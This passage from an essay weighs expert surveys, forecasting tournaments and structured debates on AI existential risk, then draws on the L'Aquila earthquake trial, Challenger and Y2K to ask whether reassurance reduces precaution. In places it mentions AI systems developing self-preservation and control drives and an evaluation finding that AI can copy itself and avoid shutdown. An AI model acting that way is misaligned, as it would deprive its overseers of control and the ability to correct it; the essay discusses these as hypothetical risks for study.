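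That limits how much the interviews should change anyone's estimate of the risk. With the invented figures used earlier for who takes which job, hearing from a worried safety researcher raises a listener's credence in the dangerous case only from 40% to about 44%, because most safety researchers would be worried either way. The interviews show that some people inside these companies take the danger seriously, which nobody could have learned from Kruel's round, but they can't show what the median employee thinks. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, advised viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

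Some experts still see almost no risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's estimate as less than 0.01%. Optimism about AI's overall effects is also still common. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. In that poll, 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, 19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative. But 30.4% of the researchers found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and only 7.8% found it wholly implausible. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced work. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half would slow or stop it, possibly citing the same poll. Even a random sample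 of 103 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

An expert who calls the risk negligible therefore no longer represents most of the field, if such an expert ever did. Someone who knows these surveys should treat that opinion as one researcher's view and not as a sign that hundreds of others are unconcerned. Hayes's "zero" was alarming mainly because it could be taken as such a sign.

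### Do the optimists know the arguments?

One of Kruel's readers had wanted to test whether ignorance explained the experts' optimism. Field (2025) tried to do this more systematically in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers of a Cambridge fellowship programme. Of these, 111 people, about 10%, responded.

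The researchers' opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch off a badly behaved one, and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they put more weight on safety research.

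In Field's survey, 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the table of results gives 77%), but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be smaller than people generally claim and still deserve concern. The 78% therefore can't be treated as the share of researchers who are worried.

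Respondents also rated how well they knew certain ideas, including instrumental convergence. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on or gathering resources, because these help with almost any goal. Kruel's readers had used this idea against Hayes when they argued that a machine built only to answer questions would seek more computing power. According to Field's abstract, only 21% of experts had heard of it. The detailed results imply a higher figure, since 63% had never heard of it or had *only* heard of it, so the other 37% must have known at least a little. By either count, most respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, and a third knew as little about the alignment problem itself.

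The respondents least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with basic AI safety concepts. Field takes this as a sign that unfamiliarity contributes to low concern, and recommends that safety researchers explain these concepts better. If unfamiliarity does contribute to low concern, much expert optimism is poor evidence that AI is safe.

The same pattern would appear if worry came before familiarity. People who find AI frightening have more reason to read about instrumental convergence than people who find the idea of a machine takeover silly. The safety fellows were presumably concerned enough to apply for the fellowship before they learned most of its vocabulary. If so, worry leads to familiarity, and informed people's worry is little evidence of whether the arguments are good. Some sceptics may also have looked briefly at the arguments, found them weak and forgotten the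 terms.

Field's sample is too small to decide between these explanations. All nine average scores reported for the safety researchers are whole multiples of one-seventh, as one would expect if only seven of them had answered. Respondents can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Of all the respondents, 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI, which is a large part of what instrumental convergence predicts, so some of them must have accepted that conclusion without knowing the term.

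The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so a sceptic could equally argue that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works. Both explanations are probably partly true. The most useful opinions would come from people who know both subjects well and didn't enter either because of a view about risk, but there may be very few of them.

### Polls or arguments

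Researchers were already arguing in 2016 about how much polls can settle. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published an article in MIT Technology Review with a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He had asked fellows of the AAAI when people would achieve superintelligence, defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never happen.

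Etzioni ran the poll to challenge the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the case for concern about AI and drawn on earlier surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports a median forecast of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Etzioni thought such surveys had asked the wrong people.

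Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked the wrong question, because his poll was about when superintelligence would arrive and the headline was about whether it was dangerous. Russell, a prominent advocate of work on the risk, had answered "more than 25 years", so he counted as unworried under Etzioni's interpretation. Bostrom's argument also didn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon.

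Dafoe and Russell were right about the poll, because a forecast of "more than 25 years" is no reason to wait if a danger is thirty years away and the solution takes thirty years to develop. Their larger point was that Bostrom's critics should answer his arguments, which is surely correct for critics who can assess them. Most people lack the ability or time to do that and have to rely on what experts think, so they need polls that ask experts about the danger itself, as AI Impacts has since done. Such polls can refute the claim that no expert is worried, but they can't show that an argument for or against the danger is sound.

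### Whether the answers are accurate

Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that their predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth". The surveys record what researchers say about the probability of extinction, and these answers can't be tested against the outcome in any useful way. Humanity's survival would favour an estimate of 1% over one of 10% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to compare the estimates.

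*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to AI Impacts' general question. Their typical estimate was close to the human researchers'. But the models learn from what people write, so their agreement is probably another case of repeating someone else's judgement rather than independent evidence.

Some of the researchers' other forecasts can be tested, and those have tended to place progress too far in the future. In 2023, respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in today's top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve long-standing open problems. By September 2026, the Los Angeles Times was reporting that people already used AI to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave machines an even chance of outdoing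 humans at every task by 2061. In the 2024 survey, that date was 2042, with the largest shift between 2022 and 2023.

Researchers might underestimate how fast AI will progress and still be right that people will control it. But underestimating progress does weaken one common reason for optimism. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, an opinion that depends on the kind of forecast researchers have repeatedly had to bring forward.

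## What forecasting tournaments and structured debates show

People who answer a survey about AI risk don't have to defend their estimates or listen to anyone who disagrees. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve predictions, brought together people with very different views of existential risk and gave them prizes for persuading one another. If one side had persuaded most of the other, outsiders would have had a good reason to adopt its estimate.

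### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats or existential risk in general. The others were superforecasters, generalists with a track record of accurate short-range predictions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in groups of only specialists or only superforecasters. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with a specialist group, and everyone debated again and made new individual forecasts.

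A tournament cannot pay forecasters for correctly predicting human extinction. Scott Alexander explains on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the organisers instead paid mostly for persuasive arguments, accurate forecasts of smaller and nearer events, and correct guesses about what other participants would predict. Rewarding these guesses, a method called reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to think hard about 2100 even though nobody can check their forecasts until then.

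Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

Four months of discussion did not materially move either side, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report.

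The specialists' 3% is lower than the 5% and 10% medians of the AI Impacts surveys, but the questions differed. AI Impacts also asked about permanent disempowerment and set no deadline in its general question. A future in which AI takes control but leaves billions of people alive would count as a catastrophe in the surveys but not in the tournament. Within the tournament, about 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

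Very small probabilities are hard to measure. The organisers also asked members of the public about extinction, and the median answer was 5% with one wording and about 1 in 15 million with another, which used odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. Superforecasters work with probabilities all the time, so their answers probably depend less on wording, but the difference between 0.38% and, say, 0.1% may not mean much.

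### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger and colleagues think the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed all the evidence by the rules of probability. They find it less puzzling if participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing views, and did so more freely about distant events because those forecasts could not soon be checked. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

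That pattern also has an innocent explanation, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous around 2060 should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The researchers also found that the same people overestimated how worried the other participants would be, which is harder to excuse. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, admitted to something similar. In the account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who thought recent AI progress was hype, and he was unprepared to answer them.

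McCluskey also had a low opinion of the debate. The organisers spread it over 59 questions and asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he saw only a small part of the tournament. He also couldn't get the superforecasters who suspected hype to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. If his experience was typical, few superforecasters heard the case for worry argued well, so their lack of worry is weak evidence against it.

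Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, far above either group's estimate. After considering whether he had to accept the tournament's answer, he went down to 20–25%. This change amounts to treating the forecasters' optimism as 1.5 to 2 times as likely in a world where humanity survives AI as in one where it doesn't. He might have lowered his estimate further, but the superforecasters' arguments, as McCluskey reported them, struck him as ones he had already heard and rejected. He had little reason to worry that the forecasters' optimism would itself raise the risk, since most superforecasters don't build AI and their optimism doesn't make developers less careful unless governments or companies come to rely on it.

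The participants who didn't change their estimates may have had nothing to learn from one another's numbers. The organisers had given everyone a list of earlier estimates of AI risk, several of them 5%. A superforecaster who already knew that many specialists say 5%, and had allowed for it, has no reason to react when another specialist says the same. To an observer, this looks the same as stubbornness. Distinguishing the two would require giving participants arguments they haven't heard and enough time to understand them.

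### Two camps and eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended most of them. Both camps estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that left the human population tiny or destitute for a million years.

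The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned participants' final median was still about 170 times the sceptics'.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but little of this change came from argument. Three of the six said they had moved because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a public statement by most of the field's leading figures had made coordination and a slowdown seem more likely. Experts' stated worry therefore helped to halve this person's estimate. The gloomy commenter of 2012 had predicted an effect of this kind, though a slight one. By conservation of expected evidence, if those leading figures had stayed calm, the estimate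 should have risen at least a little. We can't tell how common this reaction is from three people whom the organisers had picked for their concern, but some thoughtful forecasters do reason this way.

Ignorance of the other side's case explains little of the remaining gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read introductions to AI risk that its proponents had recommended, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Pairs from opposite camps held video calls every two weeks and had to summarise each other's views. At the end, each camp listed the other's best arguments, and its list largely matched what the other camp had written. Some participants still complained that their opponents misunderstood them, and people can repeat an argument without seeing why others find it convincing.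 The organisers had also chosen sceptics who still gave low estimates after months of the tournament, so this group was unusually hard to persuade from the start.

### What would have changed their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 events that might happen by 2030 and narrow the disagreement. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated the probability of the event and what they would think the risk was if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then used conservation of expected evidence to calculate what each participant's risk estimate would be if the event didn't happen. For example, someone who puts the risk at 25%, gives an event a 20% chance, and would lower their risk estimate to 6.2% if it happened must raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't.

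The next table shows each camp's median estimate of the risk in both cases. (Because each figure is a separate median, the rows don't balance exactly.)

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: if it happens | Concerned: if not | Sceptics: if it happens | Sceptics: if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
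| Superforecasters change their minds | 28% | 17% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| A six-month pause in AI development | 9% | 22% | 0.09% | 0.10% |

The evaluators' finding was among the events that would do most to bring the camps together, yet Rosenberg and colleagues expected it to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics would multiply their estimate of existential risk by ten if it happened, but they gave it a median probability of 1%.

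Participants hardly changed their estimates in eight weeks of debate, but they expected to change them if people they trusted changed their minds. For each camp, this was the most informative event that could happen by 2030. The concerned participants evidently took a change among alignment researchers to mean less worry, since their own estimate would then be 6% instead of 32%. Optimism from researchers who had spent years on the danger would therefore greatly reassure them, presumably because such people would relax only for a good reason. The sceptics would ignore those researchers but respond to superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants trust their peers to have noticed new information, but they can't rule out conformity.

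The concerned camp's estimate is 2.4 times as high without a pause as with one, which is close to the worked model, where strong precautions cut the chance of catastrophe by a factor of 2.5. But most participants seem to have considered everything a pause would reveal about the world, and a world that agrees to pause is probably more careful in other ways. The ratio therefore overstates or understates the effect of the pause itself.

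### What the camps disagreed about

The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned camp gave 88%, so the arrival of powerful AI didn't account for much of the gap between them. Few of the events before 2030 did either. The two camps differed over how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

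The camps' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned participants gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. Much of the sceptics' optimism about this century was therefore a belief that the harm would come later.

Rosenberg and colleagues found broader differences in outlook behind these forecasts. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants began with the fact that many large mammals went extinct on most continents after humans arrived. Both starting points are defensible, and no experiment before 2030 will show which one fits AI better.

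The sceptics gave low estimates of the risk without expecting strict regulation. Their median estimate of the chance that a government would require tests of AI models before release was 10%, against 80% in the concerned camp, although several sceptics did expect researchers to solve the problems of controlling AI. A low estimate of the risk did not always mean opposition to precautions. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

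### One evening at Harvard

The two projects involved people who had already thought about existential risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how a less practised audience responded to a single speaker. In March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study.

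They adapted AI Impacts' general question by telling the audience to assume that AI developers would proceed largely unimpeded, which brings the question closer to the underlying danger. Among the 89 people in this self-selected audience who answered both before and after the event, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine raised their estimates, six lowered them, and 54 did not change them.

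Those who had known only a little about the subject moved most, going up by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts went up, and two came down. The experts may have already taken the familiar arguments into account, or they may have stopped listening after holding a view for years.

The audience knew in advance which side Soares would take, so by Demski's rule they should have become more worried only if his case was better than they had expected. It may have been, but some may have forgotten to allow for the fact that he was there to persuade them, or felt that a higher answer was the polite one, though the poll was anonymous. An equally able optimist might have lowered the mean by as much, but nobody tested this.

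### Who has been right so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had come due, on AI, energy and weapons. Four were about how well AI would do on tests, and the next table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
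|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so more. They had expected the Olympiad result in 2035 and the specialists in 2030.

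Over all 38 questions, though, the groups were almost equally accurate. The specialists expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. The specialists expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than the superforecasters did. Their better record on AI may therefore come partly from a habit of expecting fast progress, as well as from knowledge. Neither group's typical member beat a simple formula that extended existing trends.

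Some more recent forecasts of AI progress have also been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The reader added that earlier models had solved one each and three in total.

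Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was basically right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, Cybench, which tests hacking skills.

### From AI progress to extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The data therefore don't support the inference that people who underestimated AI progress also underestimate the risk of disaster.

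The superforecasters' own conditional estimates help explain why. When the organisers asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose only from 0.38% to 1%. On these figures, a superforecaster who accepted having been completely wrong about the speed of AI would still be well below the specialists' 3%. Most of the dispute is about what powerful AI would do and how people would respond, which no mathematics test can measure. Speed still matters somewhat, because people would have less time to take precautions if AGI came early.

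A rough calculation puts a limit on what the record is worth. On average, the specialists gave the four AI results a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, so the results favour the specialists' view of AI progress by about 2.5 to 1. (Multiplying the four separate ratios gives 65 to 1, but that treats the results as independent, when one cause, unexpectedly fast progress, probably lies behind them all.)

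If the group that is closer to the truth about extinction has a 60% chance of also being closer about AI progress, the likelihood ratio in favour of the specialists' view of extinction is only about 1.2. The ratio is about 1.6 if that chance is 75%, and 1 if it is 50%, which would mean the two kinds of judgement are unrelated. The near-zero correlations suggest a ratio towards the lower end of this range. Someone who had trusted both groups equally, and so estimated a 1.7% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, would now estimate between 1.7% and 2.0%.

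Stronger evidence about AI progress wouldn't change this much. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the specialists 9%, that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. If he does, that evidence will favour the specialists on AI progress by 9 to 1. But if there is only a 60% chance that the group with better judgement about AI progress also has better judgement about extinction, the evidence can favour the specialists on extinction by at most 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, however badly the superforecasters misjudged AI progress.

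## Whether reassurance reduces precaution

The argument that expert optimism should raise estimates of existential risk depends on people taking less care after experts reassure them. Surveys and forecasting tournaments can't establish this because they record people's opinions, not their behavior. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Italy, where courts spent more than a decade deciding whether an official's reassurance before an earthquake had caused deaths.

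### What officials told L'Aquila

The Italian city of L'Aquila lies in a dangerous earthquake zone, and earthquakes largely destroyed it in 1461 and 1703. By custom, many families there left the house after a strong tremor in case a bigger one followed. Vincenzo Vittorini, a local surgeon, told the journalist Hall (*At Fault?*, 2011) that when the ground shook at night, his father took the family to a small square, where the children slept in the car with their mother while the fathers stood outside smoking until morning.

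A swarm of small tremors began in late 2008. The prosecutor later counted 304 between 1 January and 5 April 2009. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, added to the alarm by predicting earthquakes from radon gas, a method that scientists don't accept. On 30 March a magnitude 4.1 shock hit L'Aquila. According to Crispi's *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (2018), the regional civil protection office announced the same day that it expected no more shocks. Guido Bertolaso, the head of the national Civil Protection Department, called a meeting in L'Aquila of the Major Risks Commission, the government's scientific advisers on disasters.

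The commission met for about an hour on 31 March. Enzo Boschi, the president of the national geophysics institute, said that an earthquake like the one in 1703 was unlikely in the short term but could not be ruled out completely. Residents heard a much more comforting message from Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy. He had recorded a television interview a few hours before the meeting, and broadcasters aired it afterwards. According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, he told viewers that scientists saw "no danger" because the tremors were discharging energy. When a journalist suggested that everyone have a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a Montepulciano.

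Two of the scientists at the meeting later told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with the claim about energy. But the commission did not publish its usual statement, and nobody prepared the minutes until after the earthquake.

Two more shocks hit the city, at 22:48 on 5 April and 00:39 on 6 April. Neither was stronger than the shock of 30 March. De Bernardinis had said he did not expect the tremors to grow, and the prosecution argued that these shocks seemed to prove him right to anyone who believed him. At 03:32 an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people.

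On 30 March, Vittorini had urged his wife and son to leave the house. On the night of 5 April, he remembered what the officials had said and persuaded his wife and nine-year-old daughter to stay in, and both died when the building collapsed. Maurizio Cora, a lawyer, had taken his family to the castle grounds after the March shock. In testimony quoted by Crikey, he said that this time they discussed the situation "rationally", recalled the reassurances and stayed at home. His wife and two daughters died. Guido Fioravanti lost both parents. International Business Times UK quotes him as saying that they had also repeated the commission's message to themselves and stayed.

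Vittorini's and Cora's accounts are unusually good evidence, because both men had acted on the old custom six days earlier. But more had changed since then than the reassurance. The city had gone almost a week without a disaster, and after 300 tremors some people may have been tired of going outside. The witnesses were also bereaved, and some were parties to the case, so they may have remembered the officials' words as more decisive than they were.

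De Bernardinis recorded the interview before the experts met, and Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports that most experts considered his claim about energy false. In the terms of the worked model, his optimism therefore gave residents no evidence about the danger and could only have a causal effect.

### How the courts ruled on causation

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter over 29 of the deaths, accusing them of assessing the risk badly and giving false reassurance. Many people wrongly believed they were accused of failing to predict the earthquake.

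The courts considered each victim separately. According to Crispi, they asked whether the victim had found the message reassuring, whether the victim had stayed indoors because of it, and whether the victim, if they had gone out, would still have been outside at 3:32. The third question matters because someone who had gone back to bed at two o'clock would have died anyway.

In October 2012 the trial judge, Marco Billi, convicted all seven and sentenced them to six years in prison. He found, according to Columbia Law School's summary, that at least 29 people who would normally have left their homes had stayed because of the official's message. The defence had argued that the victims chose freely to stay, which broke the chain of causation. Billi replied that the choice only seemed free, because the information behind it was incomplete and untrue.

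Crispi agrees with critics who thought this reply confused whether a message is true with whether it causes someone to stay. A message causes someone to stay if they treat it as a good reason to stay, so even an accurate reassurance can reduce precaution. A resident who was accurately told that a major earthquake was unlikely might also have gone to bed.

In November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. They convicted him over 13 of the 29 deaths. Cartlidge (2015), in *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*, reports that the judges accepted that reassurance had been decisive in keeping some victims indoors, but held De Bernardinis alone responsible for it. The judges also thought scientists in 2009 had no reason to believe that a swarm made a major earthquake more likely. Francesco Mulargia, a seismologist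 who later sat on the commission, called that scientifically false. In his view, 99 swarms in 100 lead to nothing, but a swarm is still an important warning sign.

The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, upheld the result in November 2015. *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, from INGV, the institute Boschi had led, reports the final acquittal of the six. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that De Bernardinis's conviction stood.

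The defence had also argued that a court can't trace cause and effect through another person's mind in a negligence case. The Court of Cassation disagreed. According to Crispi, it reasoned that a court can start from a generalisation about how most people behave in a given situation and then check whether it fits the particular person. It would not convict merely because a statement was the kind that could mislead people, or rely on one person's story without a supporting generalisation.

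Cavallo (2016), who welcomed the acquittals, objected in *Qualche considerazione sulla sentenza di Appello* that reasoning from probabilities can never give the certainty that a conviction needs. But by that standard courts could convict almost nobody, since nearly all evidence about why people act is probabilistic.

The civil courts were harder on the victims. In a case about one collapsed apartment block, a judge put about 30% of the fault on the people who had stayed inside after two strong shocks, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila, giudice taglia risarcimento*. In another case, about seven students, the appeal court found no certain evidence that the reassurances had affected what they did, L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake* reports. The judges called the students' decision to stay inside incautious, according to L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento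 per gli studenti morti* (2024), and their families had to pay the legal costs.

The criminal courts therefore blamed reassurance for 13 deaths, about 4% of the total. This figure doesn't measure the whole effect of reassurance, because prosecutors brought charges over only 29 deaths and a criminal court must exclude cases where reassurance was probably decisive but nobody could prove it. The rulings support the claim that reassurance from an official can make some people abandon a precaution, even one they have practised since childhood.

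### Managers, engineers and the space shuttle

The residents of L'Aquila could protect only themselves and their families, whereas the optimists at NASA were the managers who decided how much risk was acceptable for everyone on board.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated, and his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the lowest. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

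The range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights failed. Feynman thought that special care might bring the failure rate of a solid-fuel rocket slightly below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. NASA officials replied that those rockets were uncrewed, and that a crewed shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

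The engineers did not all agree either. Feynman collected several estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Source | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

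The manufacturer's engineers were far more optimistic than the engineers at Marshall, as one would expect if people's incentives or choice of employer affected their estimates.

Low estimates went together with weaker safety rules. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the solid rocket boosters. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some of these rings, one of them by a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion showed that something was wrong. He compared relying on earlier successes to playing Russian roulette and taking comfort from surviving the first shot.

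The same thing happened with cracks in the turbine blades of a fuel pump. NASA had originally let a part run for only half as long as two samples had lasted without failing. After inspectors found cracks at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, NASA made that the limit. Officials then argued that only a completely broken blade, not a cracked one, counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

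The shuttle's safe flights were only weak evidence for the managers' estimate. Before Challenger's last launch, shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss. The chance of that was 79% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated. The record therefore favoured the managers' estimate by less than 1.3 to 1. It would have taken about 230 safe flights to favour it by 10 to 1. The loss of Challenger then favoured the engineers' estimate by 1,000 to 1.

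It is less clear that optimism *caused* the weak precautions. Managers who wanted to keep launching had a reason both to relax the rules and to quote a low risk, so the pressure to fly may have produced both. Feynman left open whether NASA exaggerated its reliability for internal or external audiences. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA*, he thought the agency had either deliberately misled Congress and the public or lacked common sense. If managers did not believe their own figure, correcting it would not have made them more careful. The engineers were worried, but their worry was not enough to stop the launches.

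### The year-2000 problem

Alarm can also lead to precaution. Many computer programs once stored a year as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the 1990s experts warned that this might disrupt banks, power supplies and transport, and governments and companies spent heavily on finding and correcting the faulty code. Few serious failures followed. Many people then mocked the warnings as a scare, while programmers who had done the repairs said their work was the reason so few failures occurred.

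The quiet New Year can't by itself settle whether the danger was real. If it was, the repairs might have had a 90% chance of preventing serious trouble. A quiet New Year would then have been 90% likely with a real danger and nearly 100% likely with an imaginary one, which favours the sceptics by only about 1.1 to 1.

Organisations that prepared very little are a better test. Sceptics point out that many small businesses and some countries did much less and also had no serious trouble. Defenders of the repairs reply that they often depended less on old software, used products that suppliers had already corrected for bigger customers, and could fix small faults as they appeared. Both sides may be partly right, since the date error was real but some of the money probably went on systems that would have worked without repairs.

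The year-2000 repairs are good evidence that experts' worry can produce precaution, but weaker evidence that it would do so with AI. Everyone knew the year-2000 deadline, programmers could find the fault by reading or testing the code, and a company that ignored it risked its own business. The danger from AI has no agreed date, researchers disagree about what the fault would be, and a developer that takes care bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit.

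### False alarms and fatalism

Reassurance may make people careless, but the usual objection to constant warnings from experts is that people stop listening after too many false alarms.

Giuseppe Grandori and his colleagues had studied earthquake swarms in three parts of Italy outside L'Aquila and found that a medium-sized shock was followed by a major earthquake within days about 2% of the time. Grandori told Hall that the figure was probably similar around L'Aquila, in which case an alert after such a shock would be a false alarm about 98% of the time.

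How much a false alarm should damage trust depends on what the forecaster claimed. If a forecaster accurately gives each of ten possible earthquakes a 2% chance, there is an 82% chance that none will happen, so ten false alarms are little reason to stop listening. If the forecaster had given each earthquake a 50% chance, ten false alarms would have a probability below one in a thousand, and listeners should conclude that the forecaster was badly wrong. A failed warning about AI should therefore damage trust much more if it named a date or expressed near-certainty than if it gave a 10% risk.

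People don't necessarily react to false alarms this carefully, but the custom in L'Aquila had lasted through many of them. By Grandori's figure, a family that went outside after every medium-sized shock would do so needlessly about 49 times in 50, and parents still taught their children to do it. Going outside took little effort, and nobody had to decide each time whether to believe an expert. People would probably not keep up an expensive precaution, such as delaying a profitable technology for years, through 49 false alarms.

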